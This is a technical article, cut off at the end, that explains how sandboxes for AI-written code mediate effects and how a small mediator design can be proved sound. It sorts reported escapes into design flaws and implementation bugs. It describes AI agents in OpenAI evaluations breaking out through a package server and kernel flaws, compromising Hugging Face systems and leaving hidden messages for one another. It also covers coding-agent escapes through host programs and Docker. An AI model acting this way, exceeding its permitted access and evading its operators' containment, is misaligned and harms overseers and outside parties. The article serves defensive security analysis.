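# Verified designs and implementation bugs in sandboxes for AI-written code

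## What a sandbox for AI-written code consists of

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact outside itself. Cloud companies use sandboxes to run untrusted programs from many customers on one machine, and operators of AI agents now use them too. In an agent, a language model plans a task and acts through software tools, one of which often runs code the model has just written. Usually no person has read that code, which may contain a mistake or follow an instruction that somebody hid in a document the model read.

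A sandbox's policy is the operator's written rule for which effects the code may have on the outside world. The mediator checks each requested effect against the policy and allows or refuses it. An escape is any effect outside the sandbox that the operator meant to forbid, whether it results from a hole in the mediator's design, a programming error, a flaw in the underlying operating system, or a second route that nobody had closed.

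A mediator can be small enough for its developers to write a machine-checked proof that its design enforces the policy for every request the code could make. The program that implements the design may still contain bugs, as may the operating system, network software and processor it depends on.

### One request, from program to disk

Suppose a user asks an agent for the total of last year's sales. The model writes a short Python program that opens a file of figures in the agent's workspace folder and adds up a column.

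The agent framework, the software that connects the model to its tools, handles the request first. In *Metis* (2026), a design for this layer, the model proposes an action, a gate admits or refuses it, and a dispatcher puts the admitted actions in order. *Agenra* (2026) describes a core that compares each tool call with the state of the task and deducts from a quota before the tool runs. Such checks apply to whole tool calls. They can determine whether and how often the agent may run programs, but a request to run a program does not list the files the program will open. *Metis* also points out that two tools can produce the same effect but go through different checks. For example, a framework might refuse to open a private file through its file-reading tool but still start a program that opens it.

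A running program can't access the disk directly. It makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the central part of an operating system that controls files, memory and network connections. The engine, the software that isolates the code from the host (the real machine), determines which kernel receives the call and how much of the call reaches the host.

The host's own kernel then compares the file's permissions with the identity of the requesting process, looks for the file only in the part of the file system visible to that process, and may apply a filter that blocks certain system calls. If the engine uses virtual machines, a hypervisor isolates each one from the host. On Linux, the hypervisor is KVM, a component of the host kernel.

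At the lowest level, the processor checks every reference to memory. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the simplest version. A register holds the first address a program may use and the number of locations after it, the hardware compares each reference with those limits, and only a program in a privileged state can change the register. Today's processors use more elaborate mechanisms, but these still work with addresses and privileges, not files or websites.

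*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five sandbox products and reduces this path to four layers: the code, the kernel it calls, the runtime between that kernel and the machine, and the host kernel. An attack on the host kernel has to pass through the runtime. The study excludes attacks on the control software around the sandbox and leaks through the processor's internals, so a good result is not evidence that the control software or the processor is secure.

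### The reference monitor

The idea of putting one check in the path of every request comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. The panel considered the threat from a malicious user with permission to write and run programs. AI-written code is in much the same position, since it starts inside the system and can execute arbitrary instructions.

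The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised kinds of reference. Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism that implements it:

- It must be tamper-proof. A program that can alter the checks can also switch them off.
- It must always run. If the system suspends it for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
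- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a mainframe operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not always run. Even if the operating system itself counted as the reference monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. It was not tamper-proof either, since several teams had already broken in.

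Saltzer and Schroeder gave the second requirement its usual name, complete mediation. For a sandbox, it means that no effect reaches the outside without passing through the mediator. They wrote that the rule applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal running, and that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They added that a system that stores the result of an earlier check to save time must update it when the permission changes.

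They also pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. In a sandbox, the mediator is the guard, and the engine, kernel and hardware make up the wall. Several papers from 2026 apply this to agents. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), mediation is complete only if the agent, including every process that runs on its behalf, has no other way to act. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) notes that a specification can require a valid permit for each action that goes through the checkpoint, but whether every path to the effect goes through the checkpoint depends on the particular installation. For example, an agent may hold a spare password or be able to reach an administrator's interface. Somebody has to list all the components that can produce the effect and close the other routes.

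A sandbox's trusted computing base is everything whose failure can break the sandbox's guarantee. "Trusted" means that the guarantee depends on a component, whether or not the component deserves the trust. The base includes the mediator, the processor, the parts of the engine and host kernel that maintain the sandbox's boundary, and the tools that built them. (Anderson already wanted compilers free of hidden trapdoors, or an independent check of their output.) Saltzer and Schroeder wanted these components kept small because reviewers have to read the code line by line to find unwanted ways in. Normal use does not reveal them, because normal users do not try improper access.

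*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (2026) argues for leaving AI-written code with no authority to act. The code proposes effects, and a fixed, handwritten mediator performs them after a check. This takes less work than verifying each AI-written program, because the model keeps writing new code while the mediator stays the same. The paper concedes that a system with proofs all the way down to a trusted model of the machine would need no mediator. It is a position paper, without an implementation or a proof of its own.

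### Which kernel the code calls

Engines fall into three classes, and the clearest way to tell them apart is to ask which kernel receives the untrusted code's system calls.

In a container, the code runs on the host's own kernel. A Linux container combines several features. Namespaces give a process a private view of files, users and network, control groups cap its use of memory and processor time, and the seccomp-bpf filter restricts its system calls. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, regard the filter as the most important security boundary. The operator must trade security against compatibility, because blocking a call may break some program. They note that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04 needed 224. Any kernel flaw that the code can trigger through the calls still allowed is a flaw in the host's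 kernel.

A userspace kernel sits between the code and the host kernel and handles the code's system calls itself. The best-known example is gVisor, which its developers now present as *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*. Its central component, the Sentry, reimplements the Linux system calls in the Go programming language and runs on the host as an ordinary program. When the code requests its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and answers without calling the host. For file reads, gVisor's *Security Model* explains that a separate process, the Gofer, manages the container's files and gives the Sentry access to particular ones. The Sentry may then make its own read call to the host, but it never passes the code's call through. The developers claim that an attacker would have to defeat both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. They exclude attacks through the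 processor's side channels and anything the operator's configuration already permits.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own guest kernel and few emulated devices. The untrusted code calls this guest kernel, which is a real Linux kernel that the operator also treats as hostile. The program that runs the virtual machine and emulates its hardware is called a virtual machine monitor. Firecracker, a monitor that Amazon Web Services built for its own cloud, emulates network and disk devices, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. QEMU, the general-purpose alternative, emulates more than 40 devices. In 2020, Agache and colleagues estimated that Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code and QEMU more than 1.4 million. Both also rely on KVM, part of the host's Linux kernel, which added another 120,000 lines. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Linux enlarges the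 trusted computing base. In case an attacker takes over Firecracker, a wrapper called the jailer confines it with much the same Linux features that make up a container.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran at least one product from each class with default settings on the same Linux machine. The last column of the table gives the number of different system calls they traced on the host while the code loaded two common data-analysis libraries.

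| Engine class | Kernel that the code calls | Product | Kernel name visible inside | Different host calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | daytona | 6.8.0-100-generic, same as the host | 62 |
| Userspace kernel | gVisor's imitation of Linux | gVisor | 4.19.0-gvisor | 41 |
| MicroVM | A separate guest Linux | e2b, on Firecracker | 6.1.158 | 13 |

The number of calls also varies within a class. Two other microVM products in the study came to 8 and 25 calls. The product with 25 had no system-call filter on its monitor, whereas e2b's filter allowed 55 calls and gVisor's allowed 84. The number of calls does not measure safety by itself, since one badly written call can be enough to make a sandbox unsafe.

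The classes also differ in what the engine can check. A container's host kernel and gVisor both handle file requests by name. Firecracker by design gives the guest a virtual disk and no shared folder, so it receives requests for numbered blocks, without file names. An operator who wants to confine reads to one folder has to either put only that folder on the disk or route file requests to a mediator outside the microVM.

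### A small mediator as an example

A policy with three rules is enough to show most of what can go right and wrong:

- The code may read files only under one workspace folder.
- It may download packages, the ready-made libraries that programs build on, only through one proxy. A proxy is a server that fetches things from the network on a program's behalf.
- It may take at most N steps in a run. The operator fixes N in advance, and each request that the mediator allows counts as one step.

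The mediator blocks everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying by default because a mistake in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through unnoticed. The mediator should also count a step before it performs the effect, as *Agenra* does with its quota. Otherwise, a request that took effect and then crashed would not be counted.

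Although the policy is short, it adds a lot to the trusted computing base. The proxy is the only network service the code can reach, so a flaw in the proxy could give the code access to the open internet even while the mediator works as designed.

### What a proof adds to a test

A test runs the mediator on particular requests and compares the results with the policy, so it can reveal faults but can't show that the mediator handles other requests correctly. Anderson made this point about "tiger teams", groups that a system's owners assign to break into it. If a team fails, the security of the system is still unknown. Saltzer and Schroeder traced the difficulty to the negative goal of preventing all unauthorised access, because showing that it has been met requires anticipating every possible threat.

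Testing every request is infeasible even for the toy mediator. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ file names of 20 lower-case letters, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 600 billion years. A proof relies on the mediator's rules instead. For example, the step count starts at zero, each allowed request raises it by one, and the mediator allows nothing once the count has reached N, so no sequence of requests can get more than N steps. This short argument covers infinitely many cases, and a computer can check each line of it.

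Anderson split the task of verifying a mediator into proving that a model of it is secure and demonstrating that the system people actually run corresponds to the model. Design-level verification is a machine-checked proof that the model enforces the policy for every possible request. Code-level verification is a machine-checked proof about the program itself, in source or binary form. A design-level proof covers only a description of the mediator, so it can't rule out bugs in the program. If a programmer writes "if the count is at most N" where the model has "if the count is less than N", the program allows one step too many, even though the proof about the model is still valid.

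Even a project that runs the functions it has proved relies on parts it has not proved. *Agenra* executes its verified core in operation, but the proof does not cover the external tools or the Python code that carries requests to the core. When a task needs human approval, the core checks that the approval exists and has not been used before, but it cannot check whether the reviewer judged well.

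The programmer's slip with N is an implementation bug, because the code departs from a design that would have prevented the failure. A design flaw is a fault that remains even if the code follows its design exactly. For example, a design that counted file reads but not downloads would be flawed, and an attempt to prove the step limit would fail and expose the flaw. A hole in the host kernel that lets the AI-written code reach the disk without any request to the mediator fits neither category, because the model of the mediator doesn't include the kernel. Anyone who has to build or judge a sandbox therefore needs to know which escapes a proved design would have prevented, and what to do about the rest.

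## Telling design flaws from implementation bugs in real escapes

News of an escape usually includes the name of the component that failed, but the name alone isn't enough to tell whether a verified design would have prevented the escape. A package proxy can let code reach the internet because a programmer left out a check, an administrator chose a wrong setting, or the operator's rule allowed the connection all along. A proof that assumes the proxy behaves correctly would have prevented none of these.

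### Four questions and five causes

To classify an escape, an investigator first decides which effect the operator meant to forbid and which component counts as the mediator. The investigator then answers four questions, in order, to find the cause.

1. Did the effect pass through the mediator? If it did not, skip to question 4.
2. Did the policy allow it? If so, the cause is a wrong policy. The mediator enforced the written rule, and the written rule differed from what the operator wanted.
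3. Did the mediator's code follow its design? If not, the cause is a bug in the mediator.
4. Did a component that the design assumes correct fail? Settings count as a component here. If the code of a kernel, engine, proxy or processor misbehaved, the cause is a bug in another trusted component. If the code worked but its settings differed from what the design requires, the cause is faulty configuration. If nothing failed, the cause is incomplete mediation, because the design itself left a way out.

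The three-rule mediator from the previous section can fail in all five ways:

- Wrong policy: the code may read anything in the workspace folder, and a colleague has saved a file of passwords there.
- Bug in the mediator: the programmer's slip in comparing the step count with N. A real case is CVE-2025-66479 in Anthropic's sandbox software. The documentation promised that an empty list of allowed domains meant no network access, but the code then allowed every connection.
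- Bug in another trusted component: the hole in the host kernel that lets the code bypass the mediator.
- Faulty configuration: the operator enters the parent folder in the settings instead of the workspace folder.
- Incomplete mediation: a printing service on the host accepts jobs from the sandbox and opens whatever file a job names. The service works as its makers intended, but the mediator never receives the file request.

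An effect may pass through the mediator and violate the policy even though the code follows the design and no other component fails. Then the design's check must have missed that effect, as a step counter would miss a download. This also counts as incomplete mediation, because the effect went through without the check that the policy requires.

Asking the questions in this order helps keep reviewers from stopping at the first bug they find. Large programs always contain bugs, so a reviewer who starts by looking for one will probably find it, and may then never ask why untrusted code could reach the buggy program.

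A design-level proof directly rules out only one of the five causes, incomplete mediation, and only for the routes in the model. Ruling out bugs in the mediator requires a further proof about its code. Neither proof can rule out a wrong policy, because each can show only that the mediator enforces the policy it was given. But writing the model requires stating what every neighbouring component can do, which can expose a bad assumption before anyone has found a bug.

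An incident often contains several escapes with different causes, so the questions apply to each forbidden effect separately.

### The package server in the OpenAI incident

OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident contains enough detail to classify most of the steps as design flaws or implementation bugs. The company was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require an agent to find and exploit a security flaw. The agents worked in containers without a direct internet connection. They got packages from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched them from public registries. The toy mediator's package rule describes the same arrangement. From 8 July, agents reached the internet through Artifactory. By 13 July, while looking for solutions to their tasks, they had compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts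 AI models and datasets.

Here, the forbidden effect is contact with the open internet, and the mediator is OpenAI's outbound network controls. On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its container tried to connect to the internet directly, and the controls blocked it. It then got out through Artifactory, which opened the connection from a position in the network with wider reach. The connection therefore did not pass through the mediator as a request from the sandbox.

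Artifactory, which the design assumed was correct, also had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets a client make a server send requests to places the client can't reach itself. On this reading, the cause is a bug in another trusted component.

On that reading, the fix is to repair Artifactory, which OpenAI did. Agents had first used a request-forgery flaw to get online on 26 May. On 26 June, they exploited an unrelated flaw in how Artifactory checked tokens and gained administrator rights. OpenAI discovered the extent of the compromise on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had made the server unavailable. By the next day, it had a rebuilt server running, and had revoked the credential that many workloads shared and blocked the vulnerable functions.

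OpenAI then believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC that night, an agent reached a public bug tracker on the internet. OpenAI attributes the July escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents speed of repair as the leading factor in security and reports that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast patching helps against flaws that somebody has reported, but it could not have fixed a flaw that only the agents had found.

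Artifactory also had many flaws. JFrog's list of security advisories has 43 entries for Artifactory published between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with 20 from December 2021 to January 2026. At least six of the 43 describe flaws that could make Artifactory send requests to unintended places, and five of those six flaws are each in the code for a different kind of repository. Artifactory's job is to fetch things from elsewhere at a client's request, so an error in reading the request can easily send it to the wrong address.

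Suppose OpenAI's designers had tried to prove that code in the sandbox can't cause a connection to any machine outside an approved list. Their model of the system would have had to include Artifactory, because untrusted code could send it requests. If they had assumed that Artifactory contacts only the approved registries, the proof would have succeeded and the agents would still have escaped. If they had assumed that Artifactory could do anything once hostile code could talk to it, the proof would have failed. That failure would have shown that the design lacked a second filter, between Artifactory and the internet, that allows connections only to the approved registries.

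The same incident is therefore an implementation bug if the model trusts the proxy and a design flaw if it doesn't. The model with the untrusted proxy is the better guide, because Artifactory is a large general-purpose server and the design exposed it to code written as practice in breaking software. The extra filter would have limited the damage from every flaw of this class, including those not yet known. But if the approved list had included Hugging Face, the filter would not have kept the agents away from it.

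OpenAI's fixes are consistent with this. It removed Artifactory from the environment and now bars high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access, apart from a cached service for specific workflows. It also put two independent layers of network isolation around those workloads, so that a compromised service doesn't by itself open a route to the outside.

#### Messages between agents

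The agents also used Artifactory to leave messages for one another, although each was supposed to work in its own isolated container. In the first message, on 12 May, an agent asked for a file that its task lacked. Messaging this way required no software flaw, because the shared credential let agents write files to the server, where other agents could read them. After OpenAI rebuilt the server, agents put their messages in folder names instead.

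Here the effect passed through the component that checked permissions, and the permissions allowed it. The cause is a wrong policy if OpenAI's written rule let agents upload files, or faulty configuration if the rule called for read-only access and somebody had granted more. In its timeline, OpenAI calls the withdrawn credentials "reader" credentials, and JFrog writes of an upload credential "left behind". Both descriptions suggest an oversight in the configuration, but neither company has published the rule, so we can only guess which cause is right.

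A proof could have exposed the problem if the policy had forbidden one run from affecting another, but the shared storage would have looked harmless under a policy that covered only internet access.

#### JFrog's condition about anonymous access

Configuration may have played a larger part. According to JFrog's release notes, several of the repaired flaws could together lead to a critical attack when the operator has enabled anonymous access, which lets clients use Artifactory without logging in (ToolsLib, 2026, a blog relaying reporting by the news site BleepingComputer). This option is off by default. If OpenAI turned it on against its own design, faulty configuration would be one cause of the July escape.

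OpenAI's timeline contains signs of anonymous access to Artifactory. On 8 July, an agent queried Artifactory's token service without logging in, and on 9 July, Artifactory issued anonymous tokens valid for a year. On 19 July, agents found secret key material in parts of the cache readable without a login. These signs don't prove that anyone had enabled anonymous access, because JFrog's advisories include a flaw through which Artifactory could hand out an anonymous user's token even with that setting disabled. JFrog does not state whether OpenAI's server had the flaw, and OpenAI does not state whether it had enabled the setting.

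#### The remaining steps

The token flaw of 26 June was an implementation bug in another trusted component, Artifactory, which accepted a token with an invalid signature and returned a valid one with administrator rights. The flaw that agents exploited on 13 July was also an implementation bug. Artifactory processed package data unsafely before checking it, which let the agents run code on the server.

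On 19 July, agents escaped a container that ran Artifactory by exploiting a flaw in the host's Linux kernel. One kernel flaw was enough because a container shares its host's kernel. The flaw was already public, so a delay in patching also contributed. During its response, OpenAI required all workloads in this research environment to run in microVMs.

Two steps cannot be classified as design flaws or implementation bugs because OpenAI has published too little about them. It has not explained how agents gained control of the virtual machine around the sandbox on 9 July. On 26 May, agents sent write requests to Hugging Face through a web cache that gave some workloads controlled internet access. Those requests passed through a mediator, but OpenAI has not published the cache's rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether the policy allowed the requests or the code failed to stop them.

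One attempt resembles the escapes from coding tools that other researchers described the same month. An agent exploited another flaw in Artifactory to store its own container image in the cache under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the false image. If one had, OpenAI's own infrastructure would have started code from an untrusted agent, and the agent would not have needed to break out of anything at that moment.

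### Host programs that act on the agent's files

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings by the company Pillar Security in four coding tools: Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; Codex, OpenAI's coding agent; and Gemini CLI and Antigravity, both from Google. All four run on a developer's own computer, next to passwords, source code and other programs that the sandbox does not cover.

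In four of the findings, the agent changed a file in the project folder, and a program outside the sandbox later ran something because of it:

- Cursor's Python extension ran the project's Python interpreter while looking for available interpreters. The agent was able to modify that interpreter.
- Cursor's rules protected the settings of Git, a version-control program, according to where they were stored. Git can keep its settings under other names, and Cursor's Git extension acted on them.
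- Cursor took commands from a configuration file for "hooks", which are actions that a tool performs automatically at set moments, and ran them outside the sandbox.
- Antigravity ran a task from a configuration file that the agent had written, even in the product's Secure Mode.

A fifth finding affected Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Docker, a container system, runs a privileged service on the developer's machine. The sandboxed agent could reach that service, which could do things the sandbox blocked the agent from doing.

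The forbidden effect here is a command that runs on the host outside the sandbox. In the four file cases, the mediator checked the agent's write to the project folder, but another program later issued the command without going through the mediator. In the Docker case, the privileged service ran the command. None of these programs malfunctioned, since developers want an editor to find interpreters and run project tasks. The cause in all five cases is therefore incomplete mediation.

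One could also treat the write itself as the forbidden effect. The cause would then be a wrong policy, because the policy allowed writes anywhere in the project, or anywhere except certain named places. Someone who blames the policy will forbid writes to dangerous files, while someone who blames the mediation will run the host programs inside the sandbox too. The Git finding shows why the first repair is weak, since a list of dangerous names has to include every name that any host program might accept.

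Two findings involve a wrong policy under either reading. Antigravity used Seatbelt, macOS's built-in sandbox, with a profile that allowed everything except listed operations, and the list was incomplete. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying by default to avoid this danger. Codex's command-line tool ran certain commands without asking the user because their names looked harmless. One of them, a Git command for displaying information, could have side effects when the agent supplied particular options. The mediator correctly enforced its list of command names, but a command's effects also depend on its options and settings.

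Most of the vendors' replies confirm the facts. Cohen and colleagues list the Docker finding as fixed, along with all three findings specific to Cursor, two of which were fixed in Cursor 3.0.0. OpenAI patched Codex in version 0.95.0 and paid a reward for a high-severity flaw. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their rating. It considered the flaws hard to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a project with hidden instructions for the agent. Cohen and colleagues record no fix for these two findings.

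Google's argument is reasonable for deciding which flaw to repair first, but it carries less weight in judging the sandbox, which is meant to contain an agent that has already received bad instructions. Pillar sells a product that monitors what host programs do with files written by agents, so it had a reason to look for this kind of flaw and to emphasise it. The patches show that the individual flaws were real, but not that this is the most common way for agents to escape.

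A proved mediation design could have stopped the five cases of incomplete mediation, but only if its policy covered everything that results from the agent's writes. The model would have to include each host program that reads the project folder or accepts requests from the agent, and on a developer's machine that set changes with every new extension. Cohen and colleagues recommend running these programs under the agent's policy where possible. This would also make the proof easier, because the model would contain fewer programs with wider rights than the agent.

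The toy mediator avoids the difficulty only because its policy has no rule for writing files. It blocks all writes, so a coding agent could not work with it.

### Escapes that depend on where the boundary lies

Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, works with files on the user's computer and runs its code in a virtual machine. One escape combined a bug in the guest kernel with a folder that the host shared with the virtual machine. The cause is a bug in another trusted component if the boundary is between the guest's programs and the guest kernel, but if the boundary is between the virtual machine and the host, the guest kernel is untrusted and taking it over should not break the boundary.

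If the boundary is at the host, the diagnosis depends on which files the shared folder exposed and which component limited access to them. If the host shared files that the code was not supposed to access and relied on the guest kernel to hide them, the design had incomplete mediation, because it left the access checks to an untrusted component. Trying to prove that nothing in the virtual machine, including its kernel, could read or change those files would have exposed the flaw. To satisfy this policy, the host would have to check access to the folder or share only files that the code may use freely.

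The escape from Vercel Sandbox raises the same difficulty on the network side. Vercel, a cloud company, runs untrusted code in Firecracker microVMs. The customer lists the domains that the code may reach, and a filter on the host, outside the microVM, denies everything else by default. According to Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, the filter also applies the list to DNS, the system that translates domain names into addresses. When Vercel announced a million-dollar prize for breaking the sandbox, it warned that agents need only "one network path the security model failed to account for".

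Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported on 13 October that the security start-up AIR had found a way for AI agents to escape a sandbox. The escape depends on how servers validate certificates, the files that computers use to prove their identity. A specially made certificate could cause an approved server to contact a machine controlled by an attacker and pass data to it, without the sandbox itself ever connecting to that machine.

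AIR's co-founder told Smalley that Vercel needed time because it was unclear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, but could not rule it out.

Nothing forbidden happened if the policy is "the sandbox may connect only to listed domains". A proof that the filter enforces this policy would be valid but would not stop the data from leaving. If the policy is "no data from the sandbox may reach an unlisted machine", the filter checks too little, because it controls only the first connection. The cause is then incomplete mediation if the approved server handled the certificate normally, or a bug in another trusted component if the server's behaviour was a defect. Smalley's description is too brief to tell which, so the classification is provisional.

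The stronger policy is much harder to satisfy. An operator could approve only servers that it runs itself and filter their outgoing connections too. But it can't know where a public website sends the data.

Whether the OpenAI incident counts as an escape depends on which operator's sandbox is meant. Agents used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and gained full control inside that customer's container. From there, they sent requests to other services. OpenAI quotes Modal's confirmation that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". The agents had already left OpenAI's sandbox when they reached Modal, but their code stayed inside Modal's sandbox, since full control within a container is not an escape from it.

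### Misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed problems in evaluations of their own models, which they attribute to misconfiguration. To check this, an outsider needs both the written design and the settings in force at the time. If the design required a closed network and a setting left it open, their description is correct. If the written design did not require a closed network, the cause is a wrong policy, even if the fix is to change the same setting.

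A design-level proof gives little protection in such cases because it holds only for installations that match the model. The operator has to check separately that the current settings match the model, and check again whenever they change. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from its incident, noting that gaps often arise from human error or from several seemingly unrelated changes.

### The incidents compared

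These cases are not a random sample, so the number of rows for each cause can't be used to estimate how often that cause occurs. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement after Hugging Face had already made the attack public, Pillar and AIR sell security products, and reporters prefer escapes with unusual consequences. Vendors can also fix a bug in a mediator or an engine without anyone describing it as an AI escape.

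None of the published accounts describes a sandbox with a machine-checked design, so the last column of the table is a judgement about what a proof would have required. It assumes that the code and settings matched the proved design, except where the listed cause is a mismatch between them.

| Incident | Component | Cause | Would a proved mediation design have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internet access through the package server | Artifactory, request forgery | Bug in another trusted component; incomplete mediation if the server counts as untrusted | Yes, under a policy against direct and indirect contact with unlisted machines, with Artifactory modelled as untrusted |
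| OpenAI: messages between agents | Shared credential and storage | Wrong policy or faulty configuration | Only under a policy that forbids one run to affect another, and only if the credential's settings matched the design |
| OpenAI: administrator rights on the package server, 26 June | Artifactory, token check | Bug in another trusted component | No, but a design with an untrusted server could have limited the consequences |
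| OpenAI: exit from an Artifactory container, 19 July | Host Linux kernel | Bug in another trusted component, already public | No, if the model assumes a correct kernel |
| OpenAI: control of the surrounding virtual machine, 9 July | Not published | Unsorted | Unknown |
| OpenAI: write requests through the web cache, 26 May | Web cache | Unsorted | Unknown |
| Cursor: Python interpreter, Git settings and hooks (three findings) | Editor functions outside the sandbox | Incomplete mediation | Yes, under a policy that also covers what host programs do with the agent's files |
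| Antigravity: task file | Task runner outside the sandbox | Incomplete mediation | Yes, under the same policy |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI: Docker | Privileged local service | Incomplete mediation | Yes, under a policy that also covers what local services do at the agent's request |
| Antigravity: Seatbelt profile | List of forbidden operations | Wrong policy | Not under the profile as written; yes under a correct policy that denies by default |
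| Codex: commands approved by name | List of safe commands | Wrong policy | Not under the list as written; yes under a policy about the commands' effects |
| Claude Cowork | Guest kernel and shared host folder | Bug in another trusted component, or incomplete mediation if the guest kernel counts as untrusted | Yes, under a policy that protects host files from the whole virtual machine, with access checks on the host |
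| Vercel Sandbox | Network filter and approved server | Provisionally incomplete mediation | Not under a policy about first connections; yes under a policy about where data ends up, if the operator also controls the approved servers |
| Anthropic, Meta and Google: evaluations | Evaluation settings | Faulty configuration, by the companies' description | No, because the installation did not match its design |

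## Proving that the mediation design is sound

A sandbox builder can try to prove properties of each program the AI writes, or of the fixed mediator that handles every program's effects. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* argues for proving them of the mediator. Its running example is a disk driver that a language model rewrites for each new machine. The driver turns the kernel's requests into disk commands, and nobody can undo a wrong command once the disk has executed it.

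A proof about such a driver protects the disk only if several assumptions hold. The model has to supply a proof with every new version, and the prover's description of the hardware has to be complete. The tools that compile the driver have to be correct, and the machine has to run the exact binary they produce. If any of these assumptions fails, the driver still has full authority over the disk, and nothing reveals the problem.

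A missing proof is the least worrying of these failures, since an operator can refuse to run code that arrives without one. A mediator relies on counterparts of the other assumptions, and the paper does not claim that adding one makes the trusted computing base smaller. A mediator does avoid repeated work, since even a fully verified stack, which would need no mediator, would require a new proof for each rewritten driver. The argument is plausible but untested, and the paper leaves open how much a mediator would slow the driver.

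The proposed mediator checks each command against both the permissions and the kernel's original request. Suppose the kernel requests a write to blocks 100 to 107, and the driver proposes a write at block 200. Block 200 is a legal address and the data come from an authorised part of memory, so a permission check alone would allow the command. The mediator refuses the command because it doesn't match the request. A sandbox for AI-written code usually has no such request to compare with, because the program itself determines which file to open. Its mediator can enforce permissions, but it can't check whether a permitted action is the right one.

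The paper also lists six conditions for mediating a set of effects. One is that each effect alone is enough to identify the operation it belongs to. Block writes fail this condition if the policy concerns files, since the same write could be part of creating, deleting or corrupting a folder. The mediator should therefore work at the same level as the operator's policy. A rule about one workspace folder needs a mediator that receives file names, which Firecracker's virtual disk does not provide.

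### A formal model of the example

To prove anything about the three-rule mediator, a designer first defines four things:

- **Actions** are what the code can request: Read(p) for any path p, Get(k) for any package k, and Connect(d) for a direct connection to any address d.
- **The state** consists of n, the number of steps used so far, and h, a list of all effects so far. At the start, n is 0 and h is empty. The mediator needs only n, and the designer adds h for the proof.
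- **Events** are what reaches the outside: opened(p) when the mediator opens a file, sent(d, m) when it sends message m to address d, or nothing.
- **The policy** says that every opened file in h is inside the workspace, that every message in h went to the proxy, and that h has at most N entries.

The mediator's design then fits in a small table.

| Request | Condition | Event | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
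| Read(p) | p is inside the workspace and n < N | opened(p) | n rises by 1; h gains the event |
| Get(k) | n < N | sent(proxy, k) | n rises by 1; h gains the event |
| Anything else | None | Nothing | Unchanged |

Without describing the AI or its code, the model allows the next request at every step to be any action. It uses what verification researchers call havoc semantics, in which a value is arbitrary and the prover must show that the property holds for every possible value. The proof therefore covers a buggy program, a malicious one, and one that adapts its requests after every reply.

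The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. "h has at most N entries" is too weak for the proof because it is also true in a state where h has N entries and n is 0. From that state, the mediator would allow another request and make the statement false. The mediator never reaches that state, but the proof has to show this. A stronger invariant rules the state out: n equals the length of h, n is at most N, and every event in h obeys the rules about files and addresses.

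The proof has two cases:

1. Initial case: n is 0 and h is empty, so n equals the length of h and is at most N, and h contains no event that could break a rule.
2. Inductive case: assume that the invariant holds, and let the code choose any request. If the mediator refuses, nothing changes. If it allows the request, n was less than N, so n + 1 is at most N, and the length of h also grows by one. The new event is either the opening of a file inside the workspace, which the mediator has checked, or a message to the proxy, whose address the mediator fills in itself. The invariant therefore still holds.

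Every run consists of such steps, so the policy holds throughout runs of any length. If the designer had written n ≤ N in the table, the inductive case would have failed at n = N, because the mediator would have allowed one more request.

This proof assumes that the test for "inside the workspace" always gives the right answer and that each row of the table is one indivisible action. If two requests arrive together when one step is left, a real mediator might check both before counting either, and so allow N + 1 steps. The proofs in *Agenra* explicitly assume that calls come one at a time. In *Don't Trust the Code*, the mediator holds a lock from the check until it has recorded the effect.

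A mediator that refuses every request would also satisfy the policy. *Agenra* therefore treats preserving legitimate workflows as a separate property, and gives an example in which one small change damages both safety and usefulness. A mediator searches two permissions in order. The first allows one deletion of file B, and the second allows one deletion of file A. An administrator then widens the first to cover either file. If an agent deletes A, it uses up the first permission, so it can no longer delete B but can delete A again. *Agenra* has checks for such changes. The researchers wrote 51 revisions to test the checks, which certified all 21 that preserved the declared workflows and none of the 30 that broke one.

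### Containment verification

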